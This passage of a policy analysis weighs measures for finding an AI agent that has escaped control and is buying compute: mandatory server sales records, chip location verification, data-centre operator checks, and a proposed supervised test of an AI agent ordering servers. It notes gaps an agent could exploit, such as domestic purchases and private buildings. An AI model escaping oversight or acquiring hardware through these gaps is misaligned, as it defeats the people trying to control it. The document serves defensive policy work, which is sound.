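Reports that do not depend on suspicion would probably work better. If sellers had to record the serial numbers, buyer and installation address for every AI server, including those sold within the United States, nobody would have to guess which customer was an AI. After an escape, investigators could search the list for new companies with unexplained money and add up orders that seemed unremarkable one at a time. The record would also help against smugglers, since Hao Global and Janford both bought inside the country. It would work less well for second-hand sales and gaming cards, because many sellers are private individuals and millions of honest buyers would object to registering.

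**Location verification.** Timed signals show where a chip is but not who is running it, so a rogue agent's chips in Ohio would pass every test. The method would be more useful after an agent had escaped. If police knew from sales records which chips to look for, a recent check could locate them to within some hundreds of kilometres. Police would also have reason to inspect a chip that had moved without explanation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists measures for locating chips among those that would help in an emergency shutdown. But the Chip Security Act would apply only to exported chips, so it would not cover domestic purchases, which are the easiest for an agent to make.

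**Data-centre operators** would see the hardware for longer than anyone else. A server maker deals with the customer for a few weeks, but the operator supplies the power every day, lets technicians in and can cut the connection within minutes. Operators could refuse to install AI servers until they had spoken to a responsible person, and could keep that person's details up to date. This would not cover machines in private buildings, but in most of those it is hard to draw a constant 100 kilowatts without the electricity company knowing.

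Nobody has published a test of how these checks perform against an AI buyer. BIS or a research group could run one fairly cheaply. A supervised agent would try to order a few servers from sellers who had agreed to take part, with a person ready to cancel before payment. The sales staff would not know which orders were tests. The results would show how often the agent failed and which question stopped it. The smuggling cases can't show either.
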